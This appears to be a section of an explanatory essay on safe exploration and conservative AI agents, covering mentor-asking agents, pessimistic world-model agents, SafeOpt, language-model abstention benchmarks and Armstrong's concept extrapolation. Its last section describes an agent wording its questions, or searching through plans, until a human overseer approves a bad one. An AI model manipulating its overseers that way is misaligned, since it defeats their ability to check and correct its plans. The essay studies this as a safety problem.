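An agent with time to spare can also look again, as SafeCommit did when it checked who owned a folder before deleting files. *SafeVantage* (Lewis, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot that has to say whether a house contains a certain kind of object. A false "yes" has a loss of 5, a false "no" has a loss of 2, and an abstention has a loss of 0.5. Failing to see a kettle may only mean that the robot hasn't looked in the right room, so the system records where it has looked separately from what it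 has seen. It says "yes" only if views from two different positions place the object in about the same spot.

In 232 unfamiliar houses, with eight moves allowed, the robot answered 58% of the questions, compared with 38% for the main comparison method. It also travelled 32% less and had a slightly lower average loss (0.384 compared with 0.396). A robot that always abstained without moving would have had a loss of 0.5, so looking carefully reduced the loss by only about 23%.

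### Asking a mentor

An agent sometimes can't resolve its uncertainty by observation alone. Suppose it faces two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to tell them apart. It can find out which is which only by going through one, and then it can't come back. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. The paper instead lets the agent ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

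The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent's *regret* is measured against the mentor. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same situation and then act separately. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore builds up regret at every later step. But if the mentor would cause a disaster, the guarantee doesn't rule out the agent causing it too.

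The agent works as follows:

1. A learning rule, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which it asked because things were unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is within a distance ε of the present one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks, copies the mentor and remembers the answer.
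4. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning rule keeps improving.

The crucial assumption, *local generalisation*, is that if the agent copies the mentor's action from another situation, the chance of disaster changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if a doctor left a 3 mm spot on an X-ray alone, leaving a similar 3.1 mm spot alone should be about as safe. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails unless distance is defined so that the two spots are far apart.

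A mistake in a familiar situation adds at most Lε to the chance of disaster. The safety proof multiplies this bound by the number of mistakes, which the learning rule limits. For a run of T steps with n features, the agent sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes then grows like T^(1/(2n+2)), so the extra chance of disaster over the whole run shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). A longer planned run is safer in total because the agent uses a smaller ε and so requires closer matches.

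Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent with this property loses little reward. Its regret and its number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, so the average regret and the share of steps with a question both tend to zero. With many features, though, this happens very slowly. Ignoring constants again, the rates are:

| Features | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Length of run needed for a 10% share |
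|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | 10% | a million |
| 5 | 32% | a trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |

Starting with a record of the mentor's past decisions could reduce these numbers considerably. The theorem also assumes that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known and fairly simple class (realisability) and that the agent measures distances perfectly. Perfect distance measurement amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

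### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier designed an agent that needs no measure of similarity. It assigns a probability to each of a very large class of *world-models*, which are hypotheses about how observations and rewards follow from actions. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. It also estimates the reward the mentor would get, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

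Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve in a chemical plant. One world-model is correct, and another is identical except that all reward stops forever once somebody opens the valve. Both fit the past equally well, so their relative probability stays the same for as long as the valve stays closed. If β is high enough to include the second model, opening the valve has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

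Nobody has to tell the agent that valves are dangerous. The same argument covers any event that has never happened, provided that the class includes a model in which the event is ruinous. If w is the initial probability of the true model, and the ruinous model has c times that probability, the agent will never be the one to cause the event for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

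If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.999995.

This is the class with every possible exception, which made the unanimous learner useless because the learner could never be sure of an untested recipe. The mentor makes the class workable here. If the mentor opens the valve and the reward continues, that result refutes the ruinous model, and the agent may open the valve in future. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward eventually comes at least close to the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero.

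The agent is an idealisation that nobody could run with a realistic class of models, and the performance results have no bound on when they start to hold. They also compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent already in Hell passes this test, because no mentor could do better from there.

The precedent rule applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent wouldn't be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step. The rule also doesn't restrict events that have already happened. If a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin and heads earns twice as much, the agent will choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The ratio bound in the previous section does limit such changes in frequency.

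### Learning with nobody to ask

As AI systems multiply, giving each one a human mentor may become impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore removes the mentor and assumes a safe default. In each round the agent sees a case and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing is good in the most familiar case, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what reward committing would have brought.

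The first of two proven negative results concerns an agent that always commits in the first round to see what happens. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and very distant cases are common enough to make the average distance infinite. The expected loss from that experiment is then infinite, and no later success can make up for it. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every option once have this flaw.

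The second result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose there are T rounds and every case lies at distance T. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it always earns 1 − LT. If the two are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has an expected loss of at least (LT − 1)/2, while an agent that never commits has an expected loss of T/2. Either way, the loss grows in proportion to T. An agent that meets only strange cases can't learn safely, so it is sensible for it to abstain every time.

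Their algorithm works between these extremes. It draws a *trusted region* of radius ln T around the most familiar case and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show with high confidence that committing there is harmful. When cases are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret per round tends to zero, though again slowly if there are many features.

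The agent makes mistakes in the trusted region on purpose, so the region isn't a certain one. The radius limits the size of each mistake. In a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so if L is 1, no mistake near the edge loses much more than 14, which is little compared with a possible gain of a million. In a trillion rounds, the radius doubles and the agent accepts mistakes twice as large. This is reasonable for money but not for poisonings, because a death doesn't become more acceptable when the kitchen expects to serve more meals.

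### Growing the certain region from inside

An agent can sometimes enlarge its certain region while acting only within it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method called SafeOpt for problems such as choosing how to stimulate the spinal cord of an injured patient without causing pain. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and assumes that the outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance. A new setting x′ is then certified as safe if some safe setting x satisfies

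f(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h,

where f is the outcome and h is the lowest acceptable value.

Suppose a stimulator has a dial from 0 to 20, the patient's comfort must never fall below 2, and comfort changes by at most one point per unit on the dial. The agent knows that setting 3 is safe and always tests the highest setting it has certified:

| Setting tested | Comfort | Margin above 2 | Highest setting now certified |
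|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 8.7 |

The agent takes smaller steps as the margin shrinks, so it approaches the limit without crossing it. SafeOpt measures the outcome at each new point before going further, unlike the agent in the sorites, which ended up calling everyone a child.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt replaces f(x) with a cautious lower estimate from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a range of uncertainty for every setting. It tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, every test is safe and the method eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach. Setting 20 might suit the patient best, but if comfort at setting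 10 is only 1, the agent can never reach setting 20 by safe steps.

All of this depends on the smoothness assumption, and someone has to supply L. If comfort can actually fall by three points per unit, the first test shows only that settings 2 to 4 are safe. An agent that trusted the smaller figure and tried setting 6 might find a comfort of −4. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt compute the safe region without any such bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends the method to several safety limits at once for tuning robots, observes that many common Gaussian processes produce suitably smooth functions with high probability. A designer who drops L therefore still relies on smoothness through the choice of statistical model.

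The method also needs an outcome that gets worse gradually. Comfort declines before it turns into pain, which gives the agent a warning, but a label such as "poisonous" changes from no to yes without warning. At the edge of a vague concept, the agent may find only differing opinions and nothing to measure.

### How well language models abstain

Language models need something like a boundary region for questions they should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no proper answer. Some left out a necessary fact, some rested on a false premise, and others asked about things that nobody knows. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training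 targets.

Newer measurements show large gains on a related task, declining to answer when the model doesn't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of difficult factual questions. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, and the index is the average times 100. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43, and Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67.

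Subtracting the index from the share of right answers gives the share of wrong ones:

| Model, at its highest effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The newer model makes half as many errors, mostly because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. This share is called the *hallucination rate*. An earlier edition of the ranking showed the opposite pattern in a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, which had the lowest rate, at 1%, but a model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question. The index is also lenient for a dangerous kitchen, because it rewards a right answer as much as it penalizes a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of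 being right exceeds 50%.

A single confidence threshold may not be enough to handle boundary cases. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its answer separated correct answers from the rest, but barely separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. An agent needs to tell these two apart because looking something up helps only when the question is answerable. Models may already contain some of the information needed to do this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved but often don't indicate this in their output.

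Training rewards are a likely reason. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that on a popular test with four options per question, a random guess scores 0.25 on average and declining scores zero. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers also favors guessing, since declining never earns a reward. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call tools that didn't exist. Ravikumar proposes scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, but doesn't expect better tests to be enough.

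Changes to training can also help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the result in its title. This fits Ravikumar's explanation that models use long reasoning to make up the missing context. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) takes the more direct approach of training a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer.

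### Whether an agent has to extend its concepts

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the radioactive burrito example, thinks that staying inside familiar cases isn't enough. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he argues that people want AI to help create a safe and flourishing world, but nobody has defined "safe" or "flourishing" for all the strange situations a powerful AI could create. He says the AI must therefore extend these concepts to new situations, which he calls *concept extrapolation*.

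In one of Armstrong's toy examples, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it becomes able to change the writing, so the word no longer has to match the face. The AI should notice this and produce several candidates for what its reward was about, such as the faces or the words. Armstrong considers this the hard part. He says most of the problem is solved once an AI is hesitating between making people happy and making videos of happy people.

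Armstrong also gives a moral example. The men who declared that "all men are created equal" did not mean to give women the vote, but that principle leads fairly directly to women's suffrage. An agent that applied "equal" only to the cases those men were sure of would have left women out indefinitely.

A defender of conservatism can reply that people drew that line themselves, over more than a century, and that an agent that waited for them to draw it would have followed it. The agent can also use Armstrong's candidates cautiously, by making only pictures in which both the face and the word are happy. Armstrong accepts this as one option. It is the agreement rule again, so it protects people only if the right extrapolation is among the candidates.

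Filan found that an agent may also be unable to act at all. Suppose it has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance. The record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer every day, so tomorrow will be new in at least that respect. One candidate is that he always wants a high balance, and another is that he wants a low one once the record passes a certain length. After that point the two disagree about everything, so an agent that takes only actions acceptable under both can do nothing.

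Armstrong answered that the agent should ignore a sudden reversal unless some evidence points to it, as people do when they predict the physical world. He argued that the ordinary extrapolation is simpler and that what people say about how their values should change supports it. He also called the cautious combination of candidates a placeholder. The exchange weakens the strict conservative position, because every situation is new in some way, and an agent that never extended a concept would have no certain cases. The remaining disagreement is about how far an agent should extend a concept on its own before it consults somebody.

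### The person who has to answer

Armstrong regards asking a human as a stopgap for present systems, and the human's workload is a practical reason to agree. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks about 3% of them asks 300 questions, which take ten hours to answer at two minutes each. A person with that many questions will probably start giving approval without much thought, and the agent will then treat careless answers as reliable labels.

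The agent's wording can also determine whether a person approves its plan. "May I add a preservative that keeps the burrito fresh for a month?" and "May I add a chemical that nobody has eaten before?" could describe the same plan. If the agent is rewarded for finished burritos, training will favour the wording that gets a yes, even if nobody intended this. The agent can also search through many plans until it finds a bad one that a person will approve, as it can with other tests.

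In Plaut and colleagues' method, a fixed distance rule determines when the agent asks the mentor, who sees the situation itself instead of the agent's description of it. A designer can copy both features, for example by making the kitchen machine show the owner a complete list of ingredients, with the unfamiliar ones marked, in a format the agent can't change.

Even an honest and complete question may be too hard for the mentor to answer. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if people could trust that mentor never to carry it out. A cook who would never build a nanomachine can't necessarily tell whether one is safe. The agent therefore has a reason to ask the mentor to take over instead of asking for approval, and both theorems about mentors assume that it does. The cook then makes an ordinary burrito and doesn't have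 to understand the agent's plan. But the agent learns only that the ordinary burrito was acceptable, so its own plan stays in the boundary region.
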